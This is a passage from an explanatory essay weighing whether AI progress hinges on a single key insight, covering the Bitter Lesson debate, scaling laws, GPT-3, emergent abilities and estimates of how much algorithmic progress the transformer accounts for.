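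Yudkowsky at first thought this result contradicted Christiano's expectation of smooth progress. One estimate was that a more efficient version of MuZero would have needed about four times as much play to match it. Christiano guessed that methods had improved about fourfold and twofold in the two previous years, an average of 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, a fourfold gain would take about 1.3 years, so achieving it in one year was a discontinuity of about four months. Christiano suspected that the true gain was larger, but few people had been working on the problem, and he thought that combining two known methods would have been enough to beat the old record. Yudkowsky answered that the research leading to general AI might be just as neglected. Christiano thought this unlikely because he expects valuable fields to be crowded.

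The same method worked for several games, but a network that had mastered Go was no better at chess, and AlphaZero had to start again from random play to learn it. The loop also works best when a program can easily practise millions of times and a clear rule decides who won. Silver and colleagues describe it as most directly suited to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both can see everything. Someone running a company or treating a patient can't replay the same situation a million times, and may never learn whether another decision would have been better. MuZero removed the need for known rules, but it still needed a score to maximise and a great deal of practice. Broad ability came first from language models trained on human writing, the kind of human knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without. Reinforcement learning became important to those models only later.

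## GPT-3, the bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

People who doubt that AI needs another key insight often say that researchers already have general methods and mostly need more computing power. Two essays made this view well known. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote "The Bitter Lesson" in 2019, about a year and a half after AlphaGo Zero appeared. The writer Gwern Branwen wrote "The Scaling Hypothesis" in 2020, in response to OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

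### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge by a large margin. He attributes this to computation getting steadily cheaper. The available compute hardly changes during a single research project, so researchers get the quickest gains by building in what they know about the problem. A few years later there is far more compute, and a simpler program that can use all of it overtakes the one with built-in knowledge.

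Sutton gives four examples. In chess, most researchers tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded the same way, by adding learning from self-play to search. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods. Deep learning later did much better, using less human knowledge and more computation. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and cylinder-like shapes. Modern networks do better with little more than convolution, which applies the same small filter at every point of an image.

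Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two kinds of method that keep improving as compute grows. He argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so programmers should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover those contents. He thus agrees with Hanson that a mind contains a lot of complicated content, but thinks people shouldn't write it in by hand, as Lenat did with Cyc.

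Sutton picked these examples with hindsight, and more than compute changed in them. AlphaGo Zero, for example, also owed much of its strength to a newer type of network.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), which argues that general methods have only changed where human ingenuity is applied. Convolution works because its designers built in the knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. A network that had to learn this from data would need vastly more computation. Engineers also choose each network's structure and training method, and people prepare its training data. Performance can suffer when designers leave knowledge out. One network for self-driving cars classified a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in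 almost any light.

Sutton also mentions convolution in his essay, so he and Brooks agree on the facts and differ over how much such design matters. Brooks's reply is compatible with a missing key insight, since methods that depend on good design could still lack an important design idea. But the ideas Brooks names are ordinary engineering, and none of them would produce general AI on its own.

Brooks also thought the approach would become too expensive. He cited computer architects who believed that the time for a chip's computing power to double was lengthening from one year to twenty. But performance per dollar, the measure that matters most to AI developers, doubles about every 21 months at the rate Epoch AI found. He was right that only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, though this did not stop progress.

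Brooks's most interesting objection is that a network may need millions or billions of examples to learn something that a person learns from a handful, so he thought something was missing. GPT-3 partly met this objection the following year, because it could do some new tasks after being shown only a few examples in its prompt.

### What more compute buys

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, then:

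loss = average of −ln(p)

A model that typically gives the right token a probability of 5% has a loss of about 3. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss follows a simple formula:

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant fitted to the results. The formula assumes that developers choose the best model size for their compute and have enough data. With ten times the compute, the loss falls to 10^−0.05, or about 89%, of its earlier value. A loss of 3 becomes about 2.67, and the probability that the model typically assigns to the right token rises from 5% to about 6.9%.

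These are steeply diminishing returns. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that doubling just the data or just the parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, lowers the loss by only a few percent. The regularity of the trend impressed researchers. It held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, while large changes to a network's shape, such as the ratio of its width to its depth, hardly affected the loss.

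Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most new compute on larger models. For ten times the compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They trace part of the error to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule in every run, although the best schedule depends on how long a run lasts.

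To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, over seven points more than Gopher. It also took less compute to run.

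Their formula separates three sources of error:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will say next. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the data grows. If D stays fixed, even an infinitely large model can't get its error below E + B/D^β.

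A crowded field can miss a simple improvement. Between 2020 and 2022, several laboratories trained models of 175 to 530 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens each, when smaller models trained on more text would have performed better with the same compute. Correcting this mistake improved their models but did not transform them.

### GPT-3

In 2020 OpenAI tested how far the trend would continue. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2. GPT-3 had almost the same design, except that some layers used only part of the preceding text. OpenAI also used more text and trained for longer. To isolate the effect of model size, the team trained seven smaller versions on the same number of tokens.

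GPT-3 could learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. The prompt typically contained between 10 and 100 solved problems, followed by a new one to solve. Nobody had designed the network to do this. The ability apparently developed because it helped predict text, which often contains lists and other repeated patterns.

The results show how differently individual skills improved with size:

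| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Restoring rotated words | Language understanding (SuperGLUE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 4.6% | 50.2 |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 9.3% | 56.2 |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 10.7% | 56.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 14.5% | 60.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 16.7% | 64.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 21.9% | 63.6 |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 27.7% | 66.9 |
| 175 billion | 100% | 37.9% | 73.2 |

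In the rotated-word task, the model had to turn strings such as "lyinevitab" back into words. Scores on this task rose fairly steadily with model size, as did those on SuperGLUE, an average over eight language tests. The smaller models could barely add, but accuracy on addition then went from 12% to 56% when the model only doubled in size. The final rise to 100% looks just as abrupt, but the largest model is 13 times the size of the next one, and models of intermediate size might have shown a more gradual rise.

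To check whether GPT-3 had memorised its sums, the team searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from the test and found only 17. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation. But it could not spell words backwards, and it did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

Some of GPT-3's gains came from better prompting. In the LAMBADA test, a model supplies the last word of a passage. The previous record was 68.0%, and the latest doubling of model size had added only 1.5 points, which led some researchers to argue that scaling was not the way forward. GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples and 86.4% with examples in a fill-in-the-blank format. With the same format, the version with 2.7 billion parameters also beat the previous record holder, which had 17 billion. The examples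 made clear that the answer should be a single word. Much of the jump therefore reflects an ability that smaller models already had.

GPT-3 was a jump in size, but it was only about six months ahead of the trend. The largest ordinary language models had grown from about 100 million parameters in mid-2018 to 17 billion in early 2020, or roughly tenfold every nine months. GPT-3 brought the next tenfold increase about three months later. Its loss stayed close to the trend set by smaller models, but its gains, unlike AlphaGo Zero's, covered translation, general knowledge, arithmetic and many other tasks at once.

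### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), took these results as evidence that intelligence needs little more than simple networks and learning algorithms, trained on varied experience at a huge scale. According to the strong form of the hypothesis, once developers have an architecture that scales well and suits many kinds of data, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. If this is true and such an architecture already exists, then the second premise of the key insight argument, that present AI lacks the essential idea, is false.

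Gwern attributed a weak form of the scaling hypothesis to DeepMind. On that view, researchers must still find the right algorithms for the parts of a mammal's brain one by one, but each part will improve with scale once they have it. The weak form therefore allows for several missing insights. Gwern thought it implied few surprises until the parts were put together, but that step could be sudden if the parts depend on one another, as in the twenty-part mind discussed earlier.

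Gwern explained how text prediction could lead to general intelligence by using a model's error, measured in bits per character. A model that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits. Learning which letters are common lowers this to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. People achieve roughly 0.7, and to match them a model would have to predict the results of reasoning, the behaviour of physical objects and the plans of characters in a story.

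Important abilities can have a tiny effect on this measure. Suppose a sentence of 70 characters contains one pronoun, and only a reader who understands the sentence can tell whether it should be "he" or "she". Guessing adds one bit to the loss, or about 0.014 bits per character. Gwern concluded that the last small reductions in loss may bring the most valuable abilities. This would explain why an 11% reduction could matter so much, but it also means that the loss curve is of very little use for predicting when a particular ability will appear.

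The argument shows that a perfect predictor of human writing would need to understand a great deal, but not that training will ever produce one. Gwern had found the idea unconvincing for years because training might require more text than exists, a network might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason, or abstraction might need an entirely different architecture. GPT-3's results changed Gwern's mind because none of these problems had yet stopped the models from improving.

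According to Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), most researchers thought GPT-3 was a disappointing return on a colossal expense when it appeared. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and perhaps not in any way that GPT-2 was not.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

If smooth improvement in loss produces sudden gains in ability, scaling could bring general AI abruptly without any new idea. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects apparent cases of such gains. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays close to chance until the model reaches some scale, then rises well above chance.

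Their most telling example is judging whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, a test on which GPT-3 had done no better than chance. Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was GPT-3's design, which reads text in only one direction, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both. Google's PaLM later succeeded with one-way reading and about eight times GPT-3's compute, so a larger model was enough without the ingredient these experts had thought was missing.

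Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes them, nonlinear or discontinuous measures produce "seemingly emergent abilities", while linear or continuous ones show smooth and predictable improvement. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each one right with probability p. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the score is p^5:

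| Accuracy on each digit | Share of answers fully correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

The model's skill improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then climbs quickly. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six tasks from a large collection called BIG-Bench, the loss on the correct answers improved even while accuracy stayed near chance. They thought scoring was at best a partial explanation for the jumps, because jumps also appear in multiple-choice tests, where there are no intermediate steps to get wrong.

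Du and colleagues tested the explanation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They gave two multiple-choice exams, one of them MMLU, to models at many points during training. Besides accuracy, they measured the probability each model assigned to the right answer, and the Brier score, which averages the squared errors in those probabilities. All three measures began to improve only after pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level, so changing the scoring did not remove the threshold.

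In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied small models with 14 to 410 million parameters, comparing ten models with different random starting values at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a string that had appeared earlier in the text. The probability of the right answer stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. The timing varied greatly between random starts. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and every model with at least 160 million parameters eventually learned it.

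The sudden gain coincided with a change in attention, the part of the network that determines which earlier words it uses. Baherwani and colleagues copied up to 16 of the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, and most of the new ability appeared at once. The string task needed at least two patterns, one for attending to the previous token and another for finding what to copy. This is a small-scale example of the argument's third premise, since one pattern was little use without the other. But ordinary training produced both without anyone having to discover an idea.

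The same experiments suggest how sudden learning can produce a smooth loss curve. In an artificial task with 16 separate rules, a network learned the rules abruptly and at different times, so its total loss fell in visible steps. If a language model learns many thousands of skills this way, each step is too small to see. Kaplan and colleagues had made a similar point about the economy, which grows so smoothly that the particular inventions behind its growth can't be identified from the growth itself.

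*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports jumps that appear at the same time on several continuous measures, and notes that Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed that some jumps could be genuine. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, and researchers still can't tell in general which changes in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model. A jump within one training run need not mean a jump between generations of AI, because if larger models learn a skill more often and earlier, the average success rate can still rise gradually with scale.

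### Scale as the missing insight

The evidence for scaling can therefore support a forecast of sudden change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that specific abilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, and that experts disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are. In one of its examples, models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. If the ability to do AI research appeared like this, with no earlier sign in the loss curve, the effects could be enormous.

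However, the jumps in Wei and colleagues' survey were too spread out to look like the effect of one key insight. Among the tasks that models learned from examples in the prompt, the lowest threshold for a jump was 1.3 × 10^22 training operations and the highest was 2.5 × 10^24, about 190 times as many. If training compute grows fivefold a year, crossing that gap takes more than three years. The figure is rough because the survey compares models with different designs and data, but it suggests a long series of small jumps.

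Scaling itself can also be seen as the key insight. Gwern described OpenAI as betting that it knew an important secret, namely that the scaling hypothesis was true. He quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI founder, as recalling that the ideas already existed, but researchers lacked data, compute and the "conviction" that combining them would work. There was also an overhang, in that a large company could have afforded something like GPT-3 earlier. GPT-3 needed only about twice the estimated compute of AlphaGo Zero and cost perhaps $5 million to train.

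On this interpretation, people have already found the key insight, and it did not produce the predicted jump. GPT-2 and other precursors used the same idea and were somewhat useful. Progress after GPT-3 required years of larger training runs.

Sutton's essay is more compatible with the key insight argument than Gwern's is. In it, Sutton favours general methods of search and learning, but he doesn't claim that researchers have found the right ones or that predicting text is enough. Someone who expects a new learning algorithm to transform AI, as Byrnes does, could fully accept the bitter lesson, since that algorithm would be the kind of general method Sutton favours. Sutton wanted agents that "can discover like we can", which describes AlphaGo Zero better than GPT-3, which learned from what people had already written. He now criticises the idea that language models will lead to general AI.

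### The hypothesis in 2026

Scaling has worked far better than most researchers expected in 2020. Gwern had asked whether GPT-3 would start a race to build models a hundred times larger, trained on video and other data as well as text, and combined with reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks. An October 2025 note in the essay reads, "Roughly, yes." The forecast that larger models would not be smarter in any new way was wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that leading models now outperform PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

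This success does not settle whether the strong form is true, because developers never scaled up one method while keeping everything else the same. Better algorithms have also contributed a lot, and the best models now go through extensive reinforcement learning after pretraining. Gwern's forecast included reinforcement learning, so its use doesn't count against the broader hypothesis. But these changes mean nobody knows how capable models would be today if developers had only made GPT-3 larger and trained it on more text.

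The supply of text also limits how long developers could continue that way. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much data. If Chinchilla is the starting point, a training run of 10^26 operations would need about 18 trillion tokens, and one of 10^28 would need about 180 trillion.

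## The transformer: how much progress came from one design

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), by a team mostly at Google, introduced the transformer. Almost every large language model since has used this neural network design, including GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM. If a single algorithmic idea made modern AI possible, the transformer is the obvious candidate, and Yudkowsky put it on his 2021 list of jumps. Unlike the role of language in human evolution, the transformer's contribution can be tested directly, because anyone with a few graphics chips can train the older kind of network on modern text and measure how far behind it falls.

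### How a transformer processes text

Before 2017 the standard network for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time. After each word it updates a list of numbers that serves as its memory, and everything it retains has to fit into that list. By word 1,000, information about word 1 has gone through 999 updates, and much of it may be lost. Training is also slow because the network has to finish each word before it starts the next, which means extra processors are little help with a single text.

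A transformer compares the words with one another directly, through a calculation called self-attention. For each word the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what information would help to interpret the word, the key describes what kind of information the word carries, and the value holds that information. With the queries, keys and values of all the words stacked into tables Q, K and V, the formula is:

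Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of each key. The calculation has four steps:

1. Multiply every query by every key. This gives a score for each pair of words, which is high when the query and the key match.
2. Divide the scores by √d. Longer lists tend to produce larger scores, and very large scores would put nearly all the weight on one word and make training difficult.
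3. Turn each word's scores into weights that add up to 1. This is the softmax function, which makes each weight proportional to e raised to the score.
4. Average the values, using these weights.

In Lenat's sentence about the horse and the barn, the network might score "horse" 2, "barn" 1 and "led" 0 when it processes the word "its". The weights are then 67%, 24% and 9%, so the network's new description of "its" consists mostly of information about the horse. Training adjusts the numbers that produce the queries, keys and values until the scores are useful, so nobody has to program the scores.

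Each layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, then passes the result for each word through a small ordinary network. Because the formula doesn't depend on word order, the designers add numbers that mark each word's position.

The formula can be computed for each word without first finishing the earlier ones, so chips can work on the whole text at once. To train a language model, developers hide the words that come after each position and have the model predict the next one. A text of 1,000 words then provides about 1,000 predictions to learn from in a single parallel pass. However, the number of word pairs grows with the square of the text's length, from a million for 1,000 words to 100 million for 10,000. The gain in speed also applies mainly to training, because a finished model still writes one word at a time.

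### Precursors and the result in 2017

Attention began as an addition to networks that processed text in order. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) gave a translation network access to every word of the original sentence, where earlier networks had relied on one fixed-size summary. On an English-French test, attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a machine's translation overlaps with human ones.

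Self-attention followed in 2016. Cheng, Dong and Lapata added it to an LSTM, which let the network relate each word to earlier words in the same text. Parikh, Täckström, Das and Uszkoreit dropped word-by-word processing in a network that judged whether one sentence follows from another. It set a new record with about a tenth as many parameters as earlier systems. Uszkoreit later became one of the transformer's inventors. Lin and colleagues used self-attention to summarise sentences in early 2017. That May, a team at Facebook published a translation network that used convolution to process all positions in parallel.

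Vaswani and colleagues added a complete translation system that relied on self-attention, without an LSTM or convolution. The precursors were already valuable. Google Translate had begun using an LSTM with attention in late 2016, so this case does not support the argument's third premise, that partial versions are worth little.

The transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on a standard English-German translation test, two points above the previous best, which came from several of Facebook's convolutional networks combined. The winning system in 2014 had scored 20.7, so scores had been rising by about 1.9 points a year, and the transformer's gain equaled roughly one year of progress. Attention had added much more in 2014, nine points, though on a different pair of languages.

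The reduction in compute was more impressive. A smaller transformer also beat the old record, scoring 27.3 with about 1/23 of the training compute. Part of that difference arose because the previous record holder combined several networks, while the transformer was only one. Compared with a single convolutional network, the small transformer scored two points higher with about a third of the compute.

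### Estimating the gain from better algorithms

Researchers measure how much the transformer contributed to later systems by its compute-equivalent gain, because a translation score can't show this. The gain is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. If the old method needs 10^21 operations to reach some level of performance and the new one needs 10^20, the gain is tenfold.

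In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published language models. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a 2.83-fold gain a year, or 22,000-fold over the whole period. The estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from about five to 14 months, which would give total gains of roughly 8 million-fold and 300-fold respectively.

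They attributed a 60-fold gain to the transformer, out of a total gain of 22,000-fold. Since gains multiply, it is natural to divide the credit by logarithms, which gives the transformer ln(60)/ln(22,000), or 41%. But historical models differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell from published results which changes produced the gains. Whitfill (2025) argues that the total may also be about ten times too high, because the models with the most compute tended to have better algorithms too, and the statistical analysis can't fully separate the effects of compute and algorithms.

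### Taking the improvements out again

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find the source of the 22,000-fold gain. They began with a small modern transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version. The components included the activation function, the method of marking word positions, the learning rate schedule and the optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting the network after each training step. They measured how much more compute it took to reach the same loss after each replacement.

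Most of these changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying the separate estimates made a modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, while the measured figure was 7.9. A forecaster who multiplies gains reported in separate papers will therefore tend to overestimate the total. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at this scale, even after including generous estimates from other research for better data and other improvements they had not tested.

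To look for the rest, they trained networks of increasing size: transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. The LSTM's disadvantage grew as the target became more demanding. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Formulas fitted to the results show why:

modern transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^−0.093

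LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^−0.067

C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid. Ten times as much compute removes about 19% of a transformer's avoidable loss but only 14% of an LSTM's. According to these formulas, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the transformer's training compute. A transformer with several components from 2017 improved almost as steeply as the modern one, with an exponent of 0.089, so the later refinements changed the slope little.

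Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to the scale of real systems. They put the transformer's gain over the LSTM at about 77-fold for the compute of 2017 and 352-fold for that of 2023. The total gain from everything they counted was 3,360-fold:

| Change | Gain by 2023 | Number of doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance of data and model size | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% |
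| Other improvements | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% |

The second row is the correction that Hoffmann and colleagues demonstrated with Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues credit it and the transformer together with 88% of the gain, and the arithmetic is right:

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) = 7.17 / 8.12 = 88%

The transformer's own share is 72%, so the 88% overstates the importance of one design when quoted alone. Even 72% is a very large share for one change of architecture. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress is less steady than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of design.

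### An advantage that grows with compute

If these estimates are roughly right, the transformer shows that an idea can be decisive without causing a jump when someone finds it. Training runs in 2017 were too small to produce much of its eventual advantage. That advantage grew as companies bought more computers, and language models improved over several years. This fits the argument's first premise, that one idea can matter enormously, but not its conclusion that such an idea would cause a sudden jump.

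A 77-fold gain in 2017 was still equal to about three years of growth in the training compute of notable models, which was rising about 4.1-fold a year. This is more than the one year suggested by translation scores, partly because the 77-fold figure compares the transformer with a plain LSTM, while the translation systems it displaced already used attention or convolution. Both estimates are far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

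The jump would have been somewhat larger if the transformer had been discovered later. By 2023 its advantage was already 352-fold, so discovering it then would have equaled about 4.2 years of growth in compute, compared with three in 2017. A new idea today would need a gain of 4.1^10, or about 1.3 million-fold, to equal ten years of such growth. The transformer is therefore a poor model for the kind of leap Bostrom describes, even with a large overhang, because that leap would require a far better idea.

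Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, makes a related point about AI systems that speed up AI research. If these systems invent better algorithms faster than anyone can build computers, each algorithm will have to improve results at roughly the compute available when it is invented, and the gain may be much smaller than past experience suggests. Davidson thinks the correction is probably minor, because companies seem to compare each new model with the previous year's methods, and compute doesn't grow enormously in a year.

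Ideas of this kind are also easy to overlook. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied a transformer to small patches of images. After training on about a million pictures, it did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size, but after training on up to 300 million, it did better. Convolution has useful knowledge about images built in, as Brooks pointed out, and that knowledge helps most when examples are scarce. A laboratory that tried only the smaller dataset could reasonably have dropped the idea.

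This helps explain how a crowded and well-funded field could miss something so valuable, which is a weak point of the key insight argument. Gundlach and colleagues note that some algorithms might make small models worse and large ones better, so the missing idea could already have been published and then dismissed after a test on a small model. But developers usually try a new method at several sizes before they spend heavily on it. If its advantage grows steadily with size, they will see the trend and will probably have some useful intermediate systems along the way.

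The image results also show how widely the design spread. Researchers have since used transformers for speech, images and protein structures, a much broader range of uses than Rybka or AlphaGo Zero led to. But each of these systems needed its own training, since self-attention alone did not make a translation model good at chemistry.

### How firm the 72% is

The estimate depends on a long extrapolation. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per word of training text, the largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained used roughly 2 × 10^17 operations. They extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, about 65,000 times as many. When they changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction and kept the loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The transformer and the rebalancing together still accounted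 for most of the gain, so the ranking of causes is more reliable than the size of the gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which appears to draw on an earlier version of the paper, gives the advantage in 2017 as 91-fold, but the revised version gives it as 77-fold.

Their choice of baseline probably overstates the transformer's advantage. They used a plain one-layer LSTM of a kind available in 2012 and left out later variants. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found in their 2020 scaling study that LSTMs predict the early words of a passage about as well as transformers but stop improving after roughly 100 tokens, while transformers continue to benefit from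 more context. Longer passages might have widened the gap.

The choice of baseline can even determine whether there is any progress to explain. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network is active for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but the same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. Much of what looks like a steady stream of new ideas over the past decade may therefore be one old idea, the transformer, becoming more useful as compute increased.

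Another objection is that the experiments covered too few improvements. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a contribution to an online discussion, counts only six changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested individually. It lists many untested ones from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, including networks with hundreds of small experts, a compressed form of attention, predicting several tokens at once, and a new optimizer. This is a good objection to using the study to describe recent progress. It is weaker against the estimate for 2012 to 2023, because those models came out later. Still, many small improvements could together explain some of the 6.5-fold difference between the study's total and that of Ho and colleagues.

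Data is probably the largest omission. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models with different combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, because loss is not comparable between models trained on different text. At 10^19 operations, efficiency improved 12-fold from six years of better data and 3.7-fold from six years of better model design. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections drew on the whole web, and some used a trained classifier to select the text most likely to improve a model.

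Their comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the switch from LSTMs. It suggests that no later design change was nearly as important. If the table above included a 12-fold gain from data, the transformer's share would fall from 72% to about 55%. This adjustment is rough because the two studies cover different years and measure performance differently, and careful filtering may help small models more than large ones. Patel and Han also warn against judging model design by efficiency alone, because much of the research since 2019 made it possible to use more compute by keeping very large training runs from failing or becoming impossibly slow.

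### Designs that match the transformer

Several newer networks that don't use standard self-attention perform about as well as transformers. Gu and Dao's Mamba (2023) carries a fixed-size memory through the text, as an LSTM does, but its calculations can run in parallel during training. With three billion parameters, it matched transformers twice its size. RWKV, another network with a fixed-size memory, performed about as well as similar transformers at up to 14 billion parameters. xLSTM, an improved LSTM from Hochreiter's group, is also competitive with transformers at moderate sizes.

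These results make it doubtful that self-attention is a key insight in the strict sense of something AI cannot do without. The more general requirement may be a network that trains in parallel and keeps improving as it grows, and several designs seem to meet it. However, the rivals came years later, and their designers could borrow from the transformer and compare their work with it. The rivals show that the transformer is replaceable now. It is harder to say whether another team would soon have found something equally good in 2017, though Facebook's convolutional network suggests that others were close.

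### Progress since 2023

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now at Anthropic, wrote in a December 2026 post that algorithmic progress had been fast enough in recent years to account for most of the growth in what models can do. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable available. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which came out in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25. The 10^26 limit is about five times that amount, whereas growth of fivefold a year would have brought 125 times as much compute by 2026.

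This is strong evidence against the view that researchers only needed to make existing models larger. It also weakens the idea that recent progress comes mainly from the transformer's old advantage growing with compute, because compute per training run grew too little for that. Whatever improved these models came after the transformer, and some of it was reinforcement learning, whose effects pretraining loss does not measure.

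Kaplan's statement does not settle whether the improvement came from one idea or many, and companies keep most of their methods secret. The published loss figures look more like the result of many ideas. On Anthropic's own measure, loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, then to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model that November. The yearly fall grew from about 0.018 to 0.025 and then 0.043, so progress sped up over several models, with no single model far ahead of the trend. OpenAI's progress sped up more sharply. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022 to 2025. One important discovery could have caused that, but measured gains in overall capability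 did not speed up to match. If OpenAI did find such an idea, it has not yet produced the leap in general ability that the key insight argument predicts.

Compute still matters beyond the size of a single training run. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need enormous amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A laboratory that can run thousands of experiments will find more small improvements and is more likely to notice an idea that only works at scale.

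## Training models to reason

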